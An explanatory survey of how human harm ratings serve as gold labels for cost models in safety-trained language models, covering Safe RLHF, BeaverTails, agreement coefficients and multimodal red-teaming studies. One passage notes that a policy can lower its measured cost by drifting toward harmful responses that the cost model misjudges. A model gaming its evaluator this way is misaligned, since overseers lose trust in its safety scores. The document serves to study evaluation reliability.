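# How reliable human harm ratings are as the gold standard for safety-trained language models

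## Human harm ratings, cost models and the gap between them

A harm rating is a person's judgement of whether a piece of text could hurt someone, and sometimes of how badly. Research groups and companies collect these ratings on language models' responses and train a second model on them to score new responses without a person reading each one. They then test the second model by collecting human ratings on a sample of responses and counting every difference as the model's mistake.

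The checking step treats the human ratings as the truth. But raters get tired, misread long answers and disagree about what counts as harm, and their instructions leave many cases open. Some of the difference between the software's ratings and the human ratings may therefore come from the human ratings. The size and direction of this effect matter when judging whether safety training worked.

The scoring software, usually called a cost model, is trained on human harm labels. It gives each response a score that is higher for more harmful responses and above zero for unsafe ones. The responses come from the policy, which is the language model being trained.

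### From ratings to a cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University developed a version of this arrangement in *Safe RLHF* (2023) that later papers still build on. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the policy to produce responses which that model scores highly. They objected that a single comparison had to capture both helpfulness and harm. For example, a full answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. So they had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments.

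Raters judged harm in two stages, following a scheme that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail. In the first stage, a rater reads a question and its answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. The pair is labelled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category, though a harmful question can still be part of a safe pair if the answer defuses it. In the second stage, the rater sees several responses to one prompt, along with their safety labels, and ranks them by harm, placing every safe response ahead of every unsafe one. Raters can flag labels they think are wrong for the researchers to review, but a wrong label that nobody flags carries over into the rankings.

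Both kinds of rating are necessary, because the less harmful of two responses may still be harmful. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, went through PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of such pairs, with the language model GPT-4o-mini as judge, and classed 82.2% of the "safer" responses as unsafe. (That figure rests on a model's verdicts, not on people's.)

The cost model learns from rankings and labels together. Write $C(y,x)$ for the cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In each pair, let $y_w$ be the response the rater ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ the other one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

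$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rated pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first part of the loss is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The second is small when unsafe responses have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it. For a pair with an unsafe response of cost 2 and a safe one of cost −1, the loss is about 0.49. If the safe response had cost +1 instead, the order would still be right, but the loss would rise to about 1.75, mostly because the safe response's cost would be above zero.

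Dai and colleagues give a cost of zero to an imagined response exactly between safe and unsafe. The quantity $\sigma(C(y,x))$ is then the estimated probability that a response is more harmful than this borderline one. This probability is 0.88 for a cost of 2 and 0.27 for a cost of −1. The borderline is where the raters' labels switch from safe to unsafe, so stricter raters would have produced a different zero.

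Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that training may not put zero at the line raters draw between safe and unsafe responses. A prompt with $k$ responses yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels and push a safe response above zero because another response is safer. In their toy example with about five responses, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a slightly worse one, which raters also labelled safe, ends up at 0.1. But the example counts each label once, whereas the loss Dai and colleagues print includes both responses' labels in every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. When the example is recalculated with that weighting, the slightly worse response has a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

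The worry is stronger when developers drop the label terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a cost model fitted with a ranking loss but still uses a harm threshold of zero. A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not determine what level of harm a score of zero represents.

Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to raise its helpfulness score while keeping its average cost, as scored by the cost model, under a limit of zero in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. A policy trained this way can lower its cost by doing less harm or by drifting towards harmful responses that the cost model mistakenly scores low. The cost model's scores look the same in both cases, which is a strong reason to have people rate the responses after training.

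### The raters

The labels came from a commercial annotation firm. About 200 candidates took a test against an answer key that the researchers had written, and the project kept the 70 who matched it at least 90% of the time. Everyone hired could therefore share any mistaken view in the key. The firm's own staff reviewed each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels.

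Ji and colleagues report that they rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and that agreement then rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%. The early disagreements were about whether a factually wrong answer is therefore harmful, and how a model should handle topics such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. They credit much of the improvement to splitting one broad question about harm into a series of yes-or-no questions.

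The researchers did not require more than 90% agreement because full agreement was neither realistic nor affordable, and because insisting on it might have added more of their own biases. This is a sensible way to run a labelling project, but it means a batch could pass even if the researchers would have reversed one rating in ten.

### Checking the trained policies

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They wrote that human evaluation remained "the gold standard" but was too slow and expensive to rely on alone, so they used several evaluators.

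The quick check used a "unified" cost model trained on ratings from all three rounds. Alpaca-7B's responses had scores split about evenly between the safe and unsafe sides of zero. By the third round, most responses scored on the safe side.

For the slower check, people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared two policies' responses to the same prompt and picked the less harmful one. Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores. On harmlessness, Beaver-v3 scored 237.98 points above Alpaca-7B with human judges and 268.31 points above it with GPT-4. Under the usual Elo formula, those leads correspond to winning about 80% and 82% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues called the human and GPT-4 evaluations almost consistent, which is fair for harmlessness, but the leads on helpfulness differed more, at 363.86 points with people and 244.91 with GPT-4.

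The crowdworkers labelled responses to the evaluation prompts as safe or harmful. The share labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

The cost models had a test of their own, on rated responses held out of training:

| Cost model | Agreement with human rankings | Agreement with safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
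| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The original table reports these figures as accuracies, which assumes that the crowdworkers' labels are right. The unified model's classification differed from the crowdworkers' label for 14.17% of responses, while the quality check allowed up to 10% disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers. Because these numbers are so close, 14.17% can't be treated as the cost model's own error rate. Accuracy also dropped after round 1, when researchers began adding prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of the policy. Either the cost model or the raters may have done worse on those prompts, and the accuracies are consistent with both explanations.

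The models involved are now out of date, but the practice continues. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) still trains policies against a cost model and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two responses is less harmful. Other recent work uses a prompted language model to label harm directly, then checks those labels against human ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) did this on 3,000 responses with 18 bilingual annotators. *MME-Safety* (2026) used 35 annotators, found that GPT-4o matched them on 93.89% of severity labels for its dataset, and took this as confirmation that its automatic labelling was reliable. The logic of the check is the same as for a cost model, although a prompted judge isn't trained on the project's harm labels.

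### Three measured gaps

Each of these comparisons needs a gold label, the human rating or combination of ratings treated as correct. The way this label is chosen varies considerably. In *MME-Safety* it is a majority vote, and in *IndicSafe* a senior reviewer settles it. Ji and colleagues report 95.62% agreement on safe/unsafe labels for a cost model built from 30,207 question-answer pairs, where each gold label is one crowdworker's judgement.

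A measured gap is the difference between cost-model scores and gold labels. The term covers three quantities that can move in different directions. Among $n$ responses, let $a$ be the number with a harmless gold label that the cost model scores above zero, and $b$ the number with a harmful gold label that it scores at or below zero.

- Response-level disagreement is $(a+b)/n$, the share of single responses on which cost model and gold label differ.
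- The harm-rate gap is $(a-b)/n$, the cost model's harm rate for a policy minus the raters' harm rate for it.
- The improvement gap is the harm-rate gap before safety training minus the harm-rate gap after it. It shows by how much the cost model overstates or understates the progress from one policy to another.

An invented case with 1,000 responses from each policy shows how they come apart:

| | Gold label harmful | Cost above zero | $a$ | $b$ | Response-level disagreement | Harm-rate gap |
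|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 550 | 70 | 20 | 9% | +5 points |
| After training | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 4% | −2 points |

After training, the cost model disagrees with the raters on fewer responses, and its harm rate is closer to theirs. But the policy improved by 45 points according to the raters' labels and by 52 according to the cost model's scores, an improvement gap of 7 points. Conversely, if the cost model's harm rate were 5 points higher than the raters' both before and after training, the offset would cancel and the improvement gap would be zero.

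The Safe RLHF results give partial information about response-level disagreement, the harm-rate gap and the improvement gap. The accuracies in the earlier table show response-level disagreement. The harm rate fell by 50.63 points according to the human labels, but Dai and colleagues show the cost model's results as a scatter plot, without a matching rate, so a reader cannot calculate the harm-rate gap or the improvement gap. Comparing the two Elo leads on harmlessness gives a kind of improvement gap between GPT-4 and people, measured in Elo points instead of percentage points.

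Disagreement over individual responses also depends on which model wrote them. Ji and colleagues found that, on 140 hostile prompts, human raters, GPT-4 and the team's own moderation model disagreed more about answers from two poorly aligned Alpaca models than about answers from two safer ones. A low disagreement rate may only mean that the model being rated produced few hard cases.

### Error in the ratings

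The true gap is the difference that would remain if the human ratings contained no errors under the stated definition of harm. Suppose a cost model and a rater disagree on 14 of 100 responses, a measured gap of 14%. A perfect review of all 100 finds that the rater was wrong and the cost model right on 6 of those 14, and that both were wrong on 3 of the 86 where they agreed. The cost model was therefore wrong on $14 - 6 + 3 = 11$ responses, so the true gap is 11%.

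No such perfect review exists, so researchers study the reliability and validity of the ratings instead. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same response agree. If two people independently label 100 responses and give the same label to 80, their raw agreement is 80%. Validity is how well ratings measure the harm they are meant to measure. If raters mark every response containing the word "bomb" as harmful, their ratings will be reliable because they agree almost perfectly, but will have poor validity because they count a history lesson on the Blitz as harmful.

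It helps to split errors in safe/unsafe labels into harmful responses marked harmless and harmless responses marked harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a rater marks harmful. If 20 of 100 responses are harmful and the rater catches 15 of them, sensitivity is 0.75. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the rater marks harmless. If the same rater marks 76 of the other 80 harmless, specificity is 0.95.

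The same two measures, sensitivity and specificity, also apply to a cost model and can show errors that a single accuracy figure hides. Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled test responses. It scored all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, a sensitivity of 1.00, but it scored 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe too, a specificity of only 0.09. Its overall agreement with the labels was 57.8%, far below anything Dai and colleagues reported. Because Pandit and colleagues were presenting a rival cost model and the discrepancy is so large, the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Even a replication would treat the human labels as correct, so a cost model would still be marked wrong for scoring a response as unsafe when raters had mistakenly labelled it safe.

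In the example of the 14 disagreements, the true gap could also have been larger than the measured one. If the rater had been wrong alone on only 2 responses, and wrong together with the cost model on 5, the true gap would have been $14 - 2 + 5 = 17$. The same measured 14% can therefore make a cost model look better or worse than it is, depending on mistakes that the comparison does not reveal. Harm-rate gaps and improvement gaps differ from disagreement gaps because a response wrongly marked harmful can cancel one wrongly marked safe. For each of the three gaps, the question is when errors in the human ratings make it look larger than it is, and when they make it look smaller.

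## Agreement between raters and what it shows

Researchers measure reliability by giving the same model responses to several people and counting how often their labels match. Much of the published evidence on the quality of harm ratings comes from these comparisons.

Two raters may give the same label because both are right, because both made the same mistake, or by chance. Several statistical coefficients correct for chance matches, each with its own assumption about how often they occur, but none can correct for shared mistakes.

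### The coefficients

Raw agreement, also called percentage agreement, is usually an average over all pairs of raters when there are more than two. It does not correct for chance, so two people who label responses by tossing coins will agree about 50% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The formula for $P_e$ assumes that raters labeling by chance would still use "harmful" at their usual rate, but without looking at the response. If one rater marks a share $q_1$ of the responses harmful and the other marks a share $q_2$, then $P_e = q_1 q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Basic kappa is for two raters who label the same responses, and it treats every disagreement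 as equally serious. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters by pooling their labels to estimate chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat the gap between "mildly harmful" and "extremely harmful" as a bigger disagreement than the gap between "mildly" and "moderately harmful". It takes the disagreement across the whole set of ratings as the level expected by chance, so its value depends on how varied the responses are.

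Gwet's AC1 and AC2 have the same form as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 treats all disagreements alike, while AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. Both assume that raters judge most responses properly and guess on a few, which *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) calls an occasional-guessing model. That paper applied AC2 to five-point ratings. With two labels, chance agreement is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of responses marked harmful. It never exceeds 0.5 and falls towards zero as "harmful" labels become rare. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) used AC1 for physicians' ratings because of the "kappa paradox", in which one label is so common that kappa is low even though raters agree on almost everything.

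The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}$ is the variance that comes from real differences between responses and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance that comes from the raters. It assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the responses have a variance of 2.0 and the raters' error has a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.80. If safety training makes the responses more alike, so that their variance drops to 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.29 with exactly the same rating error.

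An ICC can describe the reliability of one person's ratings or of several people's average, and the two values can differ widely. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which studied qualitative research rather than harm, found ICCs of 0.492 to 0.545 for single ratings, while the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. *CASTLE* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.87 for ten experts who scored the safety of responses to students, and it used their average score as its gold label. If the 0.87 describes that average, the standard conversion gives an ICC of about 0.40 for a single expert. A developer who collects one rating per response can expect reliability closer to 0.40 than to 0.87.

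### The same two raters on a safer policy

Suppose two raters work independently. Each catches 85% of harmful responses and passes 97% of harmless ones, so each has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. They agree on a harmful response if both catch it or both miss it, and on a harmless one if both pass it or both wrongly flag it. If a share $p$ of the responses is truly harmful, their raw agreement is

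$$P_o = p\,(0.85^2 + 0.15^2) + (1-p)(0.97^2 + 0.03^2) = 0.745\,p + 0.9418\,(1-p)$$

and each rater marks a share $q = 0.85\,p + 0.03\,(1-p)$ as harmful.

When half the responses are harmful, raw agreement is 0.843 and each rater marks 44% of responses harmful. Chance agreement is $0.44^2 + 0.56^2 = 0.507$, so kappa is $(0.843 - 0.507)/(1 - 0.507) = 0.68$. When 2% of responses are harmful, raw agreement rises to 0.938. But each rater now marks only 4.64% harmful, so chance agreement is $0.0464^2 + 0.9536^2 = 0.912$ and kappa falls to $(0.938 - 0.912)/(1 - 0.912) = 0.30$.

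| | Half of responses harmful | 2% of responses harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark harmful | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Both raters mark harmless | 48.2% | 92.3% |
| Raters differ | 15.7% | 6.2% |
| Raw agreement | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 50.7% | 91.2% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 49.3% | 8.8% |
| AC1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Raw agreement is higher in the right-hand column because almost all the responses there are harmless, and these raters are better at recognizing harmless responses than at catching harmful ones. Kappa is lower because false alarms outnumber the harmful responses that the raters catch. When one rater marks a response harmful, the other agrees 82% of the time in the left-hand column but only 33% of the time in the right-hand column. The kappa estimate also becomes less precise, since only about 15 responses in a sample of 1,000 would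 be labeled harmful by both raters.

The raters are equally skilled in both columns. Landis and Koch proposed a common rule of thumb in 1977 that treats a kappa above 0.60 as substantial agreement, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) applies it to harm ratings. By that rule, the raters agree substantially on the policy in the left-hand column but not on the one in the right-hand column. Successful safety training, such as that of the Beaver models, moves a policy from the left-hand column towards the right-hand one. A low kappa on a well-trained policy therefore need not mean that people rated it less carefully.

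High raw agreement does not guarantee good rating either. If two people each mark a random 1% of responses harmful without reading them, they will agree 98% of the time, more often than the careful raters in the table. Their kappa is correctly 0, while their AC1 is 0.98. AC1 avoids the kappa paradox but gives near-perfect scores to people who almost always answer "harmless".

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared the verdicts of eight automatic evaluators with human labels on 1,040 responses to automated attacks, 48 of which were labeled harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 responses that were labeled harmless. It still matched the human labels on 92% of responses, but a program that called everything harmless would have matched on 95%. The rarity of harmful responses can't fully explain the tool's low kappa of 0.21, because another evaluator reached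 0.81 on the same responses. The counts of missed and wrongly flagged responses describe the tool's errors more clearly than any single coefficient.

### Agreement without accuracy

The two raters in the table made their mistakes independently. If they instead missed the same 15% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged the same 3% of harmless ones, their raw agreement would be 100% and kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be 1, but each rater would be just as inaccurate as before. If the raters in the table both misread the instructions and reversed every label, their agreement when half the responses are harmful would still be 84% and their kappa still 0.68, although about 91% of their labels would be wrong.

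Raters are unlikely to get every harm rating backwards, but they could plausibly agree on some wrong ones. Raters without medical training might all mark a confident answer as safe when it recommends a dangerous dose. A mistake in the Safe RLHF hiring test could also have led raters to agree on wrong ratings.

The labelling procedure can also produce agreement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and raters agreed perfectly on which responses were refusals. But software had flagged the refusals first, and the raters then checked its flags. Their judgements were therefore not independent, and the perfect score partly measures their willingness to accept the software's suggestions. They disagreed about whether content was harmful in 2.5% to 4.7% of responses, depending on the language.

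### The published figures

Early figures for agreement between raters vary widely. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32 among four raters who scored the success of 500 attacks on each of two models. The attacks came from Anthropic's early red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. Raters used a scale from 0 to 4, and standard Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 0 and 4, which may have lowered the figure. The researchers also didn't define "harmful" for their crowdworkers, because they considered it complex and subjective. If the four raters had equally little guidance, some of their disagreement was about what the word means.

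A year later, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, reported much higher agreement. Three people rated each response to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts on a five-point scale, and a majority vote decided whether the response broke the safety rules. Agreement, measured by Gwet's coefficients, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. It was higher for models that rarely broke the rules than for models that often did, such as Vicuna. For the two imaginary raters, AC1 likewise rises from 0.69 to 0.93 as harmful responses become rare. Agreement could therefore vary this much between Meta's batches even if its raters rated all of them equally well.

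#### BeaverTails and Safe RLHF

The smaller version of BeaverTails has only one rating per question-answer pair, but the larger version has 99,734 distinct pairs with an average of 3.34 ratings each. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful.

Both percentages include some agreement by chance. Since 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe", chance alone would produce about 51% agreement on the labels, and 50% on a choice between two responses. If the published figures are averages over pairs of raters, the chance-corrected values are about 0.63 for the labels and 0.22 for the rankings.

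The rule that safe responses rank ahead of unsafe ones settled some of the ranking comparisons in advance. When two responses had the same label, the raters had to rely on their own judgement, and they probably agreed less often than the overall rate of 60.91%. Such low agreement limits how accurate a cost model can appear when researchers test it against one person's rankings.

Dai and colleagues found that agreement also depends on the form of the question. They took responses from the first round of Safe RLHF and asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference instead of separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. Agreement was 61.65% for the single preference, compared with 66.53% for safety and 69.00% for helpfulness. The researchers approved below 80% of sampled labels for the single preference, compared with at least 90% for the separate judgements.

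Separating the questions seems to have helped raters agree, but the gain for safety was only about five points. Some of that gain may have come from the rule that safe responses outrank unsafe ones, which decides some comparisons for raters. They have no such rule when judging overall preference.

#### The multimodal red-teaming studies

Two more recent studies come from Appen, a supplier of human-labelled data. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) gave four models 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images. Seventeen trained annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), producing 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per response.

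Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799 over the whole set. By model, it was 0.818 for GPT-4o, 0.794 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.689 for Pixtral 12B and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The overall value is higher than three of the four per-model values partly because the models behaved differently. Attacks succeeded about 62% of the time against Pixtral and about 11% against Claude. Pooling the models adds many easy contrasts between clearly harmful and clearly harmless responses, which raises alpha without anyone rating more carefully.

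Annotators also marked which of the harmless responses were refusals. Across all models, they disagreed most often about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, and this accounted for more than half of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5. Van Doren and Ford think it explains Claude's low alpha. But both kinds of response score 1 on the harm scale. If Van Doren and Ford calculated alpha on that scale, confusion about refusals can't have lowered it. If they treated refusals as a separate level, alpha partly measured agreement about something other than harm.

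Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the exercise with the same prompts, four newer models and 12 annotators, and published several measures side by side for all eight models:

| Model rated | Share of ratings "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.75% | 79.27% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66.10% | 67.13% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
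| Qwen VL Plus | 61.36% | 60.39% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 37.63% | 45.67% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 45.09% | 46.11% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.85% | 70.77% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89.34% | 64.47% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 73.39% | 61.65% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Annotators look most reliable on Claude Sonnet 3.5 when agreement is measured with AC2, but nearly least reliable when it is measured with alpha. Ford and colleagues point out that when annotators disagreed about the Claude models and GPT-5, their ratings were usually only one step apart on the scale. AC2 treats a one-step difference as nearly full agreement. Alpha compares it with the disagreement expected by chance from the pooled ratings. Almost all of those ratings were low, so even a one-step difference is relatively large.

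The rarity of harm doesn't fully explain the alpha values in the table. The same 12 annotators rated Qwen Omni and GPT-5, and the two models had similar shares of "not at all harmful" ratings, at 66% and 73%. Yet alpha was 0.912 for Qwen Omni and 0.276 for GPT-5. About 18% of Qwen Omni's ratings were "very" or "extremely" harmful, compared with 5% of GPT-5's, and GPT-5 had twice Qwen Omni's share of "mildly harmful" ratings. GPT-5's responses probably included fewer clear-cut cases. Qwen Omni also refused far more often, which would affect alpha if the calculation counted refusals separately.

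The exact alpha values should be treated with some caution because the 2025 and 2026 papers report different values for the original 47,408 ratings, and neither explains the change. The value for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 0.534 in one paper and 0.280 in the other, while GPT-4o's goes from 0.818 to 0.936.

The exact agreement of 64.47% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is also odd. Since 89% of its ratings were "not at all harmful", two ratings drawn at random would match about 80% of the time on the five-point scale, and pairs of raters should agree at least about that often. If refusals count as a sixth level, random ratings would match only about 60% of the time, which makes 64.47% possible. Different handling of refusals might explain the changed alphas too. Pixtral 12B, which rarely refused, has almost the same alpha in both papers (0.689 and 0.691).

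### Why the figures can't be ranked

The apparent improvement in harm rating, from a kappa of 0.32 in 2022 to an AC2 of 0.92 in 2023, could come almost entirely from the choice of coefficient. When the two imaginary raters label a policy with 2% harmful responses, the same labels give a kappa of 0.30 and an AC1 of 0.93. The two studies also used different scales, prompts and models, so their figures can't show which group of raters did better.

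Agreement percentages are no easier to compare. The 81.68% in BeaverTails is for a choice between two labels, while the 45.67% for Pixtral 12B is for a scale with at least five levels, which gives raters more ways to differ. Agreement also depends on which scores count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the same set of 1 to 5 scores from one automatic judge had a kappa of 0.65 with the human labels when a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, and 0.31 when only a 5 did.

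A fair comparison requires different raters to label the same responses on the same scale, and researchers to use the same coefficient for all of them. The same conditions apply to the agreement figures for psychiatrists and for chemical and biological experts in later sections. Where researchers publish the full counts of who gave which label, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they need.

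### One rater at two different times

All of these figures measure agreement between different people. A single rater can also be inconsistent, passing a response in March and flagging it in May. The direct test is to put old responses back into a rater's queue some weeks later, without telling the rater, and compare the new labels with the old ones.

Having a rater label the same responses again helps to separate random errors from consistent ones. Suppose one of the two imaginary raters does this with a set of responses, half of which are harmful. The new labels will match the old ones about 84% of the time if the rater's errors are random, and 100% of the time if they come from a fixed misunderstanding of the instructions, even though just as many labels will be wrong.

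The Appen studies used the same prompts in both phases, but they can't show whether individual annotators were consistent. Seventeen people worked on the first phase and 12 on the second, and the later paper reports 29 in total, so nobody took part in both. The responses also differed between phases.

Differences in annotators' strictness also affect what the studies can show about the models. In the 2025 analysis, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had nearly twice the odds of judging an attack successful. The success rate of attacks rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stricter second group of annotators could have caused some of that increase, but probably not all of it, because the rates for the Pixtral and Qwen models fell.

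BeaverTails offers indirect evidence that standards shift during a project. Its crowdworkers came to agree much more closely with the researchers over two months, so the same response could easily have received different labels at the start and at the end. But the instructions also improved during those months, and the agreement figure covers the whole group, so we can't tell from it how often any one crowdworker would have repeated a label under unchanged instructions.

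## The question put to raters and the severity scale

A response's label depends on what researchers ask the raters. Some projects ask whether a response is unsafe, some ask which of two responses is worse, and others ask for a score on a severity scale. Each project treats the answers as its gold labels, so a cost model can match one project's label for a response and contradict another's.

### Two mild responses to one prompt

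Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My boss never pays me for overtime. How can I get back at him?" One response is a rude joke about the boss's weight. The other suggests adding a bit to the next expense claim, which is fraud, but gives no details. A careful rater could reasonably answer five questions about them like this:

| Question | Rude joke | Vague tip about expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Is it unsafe? | Yes | Yes |
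| Which is more harmful? | | This one |
| How severe is the harm? | Minor | Minor |
| How harmful do you find it, from 0 to 4? | 0 | 1 |
| How harmful would others find it, from 0 to 4? | 2 | 1 |

The yes-or-no question doesn't let raters mark a response as only just unsafe. They have to give both responses the same label as working instructions for a bomb, or call them safe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that keeps BeaverTails' strict rule that a safe response must pose no risk in any category, but uses 19 categories instead of 14. Its guidelines give a list of swear words, which the user had asked for, as an example of an unsafe response. The rude joke would probably be unsafe under the same rule.

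The ranking question forces the rater to choose. The rater ranks the tip as worse because someone could lose money or a job because of it, but the ranking doesn't record how small the difference is. A severity level records roughly how bad each response is, but it allows ties. For this reason, PKU-SafeRLHF asks for both, and raters must rank two responses with the same level unless their content is nearly identical. In one published case, both responses explained how to steal classified information from a government database and were labeled "severe", but the raters still marked one as safer.

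The last question reverses the order because this rater isn't bothered by the joke but expects other people to be. A cost model that gives the joke a higher cost than the tip would match the rater's guess about other people but not the rater's own ranking. The rater has made no mistake in either case. The true gap depends on the stated definition of harm, so it changes with the question. More careful rating can't remove a difference that comes from training the cost model on one question and testing it on another.

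### Harm as the rater sees it and as others would

There is evidence that people do answer the last two questions differently, although it concerns images and not chatbot responses. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 pictures that image generators had produced from prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Each person rated about 50 pictures from 0 to 4, once for "How harmful do you find this?" and once for "How harmful would others find this?" These are the average scores:

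| Raters | As the rater sees it | As others would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

Every group gave higher scores for other people than for themselves, and the differences between groups were smaller on the second question. Black raters scored the pictures 0.39 points higher than White raters on the first question but only 0.19 points higher on the second, and the difference between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. The wording therefore affects both the scores and how much they differ between groups of raters.

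Wang and colleagues call the two scores "harm-to-self" and "harm-to-others", but these names imply more than their questions measure. The second question asks raters to guess other people's opinions. A rater can expect others to object to a picture without believing that it would hurt them. A response may also hurt someone who never sees it, as the boss in the earlier example would lose money through the expense claim without reading the chat. Asking whether a response would hurt other people, including those who never see it, might produce different scores again.

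The paper also states that raters were more consistent about their own view than about other people's, but its agreement scores were lower for the raters' own view (0.568) than for their guess about others (0.658). People might plausibly agree more about what is generally considered offensive than about what offends them personally, but one comparison whose description contradicts its scores is weak evidence for that.

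Raters can also judge something they weren't asked to judge. Raters in the image study were told to concentrate on the picture, but their comments show that many judged the prompt too. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Text raters also have to choose whether to judge the prompt when a harmful question gets a harmless response. PKU-SafeRLHF, like BeaverTails, counts such a pair as safe. Raters who marked the response down because of the question would disagree with a cost model trained on labels that followed this rule.

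### Three levels of severity

PKU-SafeRLHF divides unsafe responses into three levels. Ji, Hong and colleagues drew on film and television ratings, American emergency management and the AI company Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. They separate the levels by how many people the harm reaches, how easily those people recover and who has to respond:

| Level | Scope | Recovery | Who must respond |
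|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort for a person, or a small effect on society, with no law broken | Short-lived, without outside help | The people affected |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, including death, or limited harm to groups, often illegal | Slow, but usually without severe long-term consequences | Government or professionals |
| Severe | Groups, with mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses | Long-lasting damage | National or international bodies |

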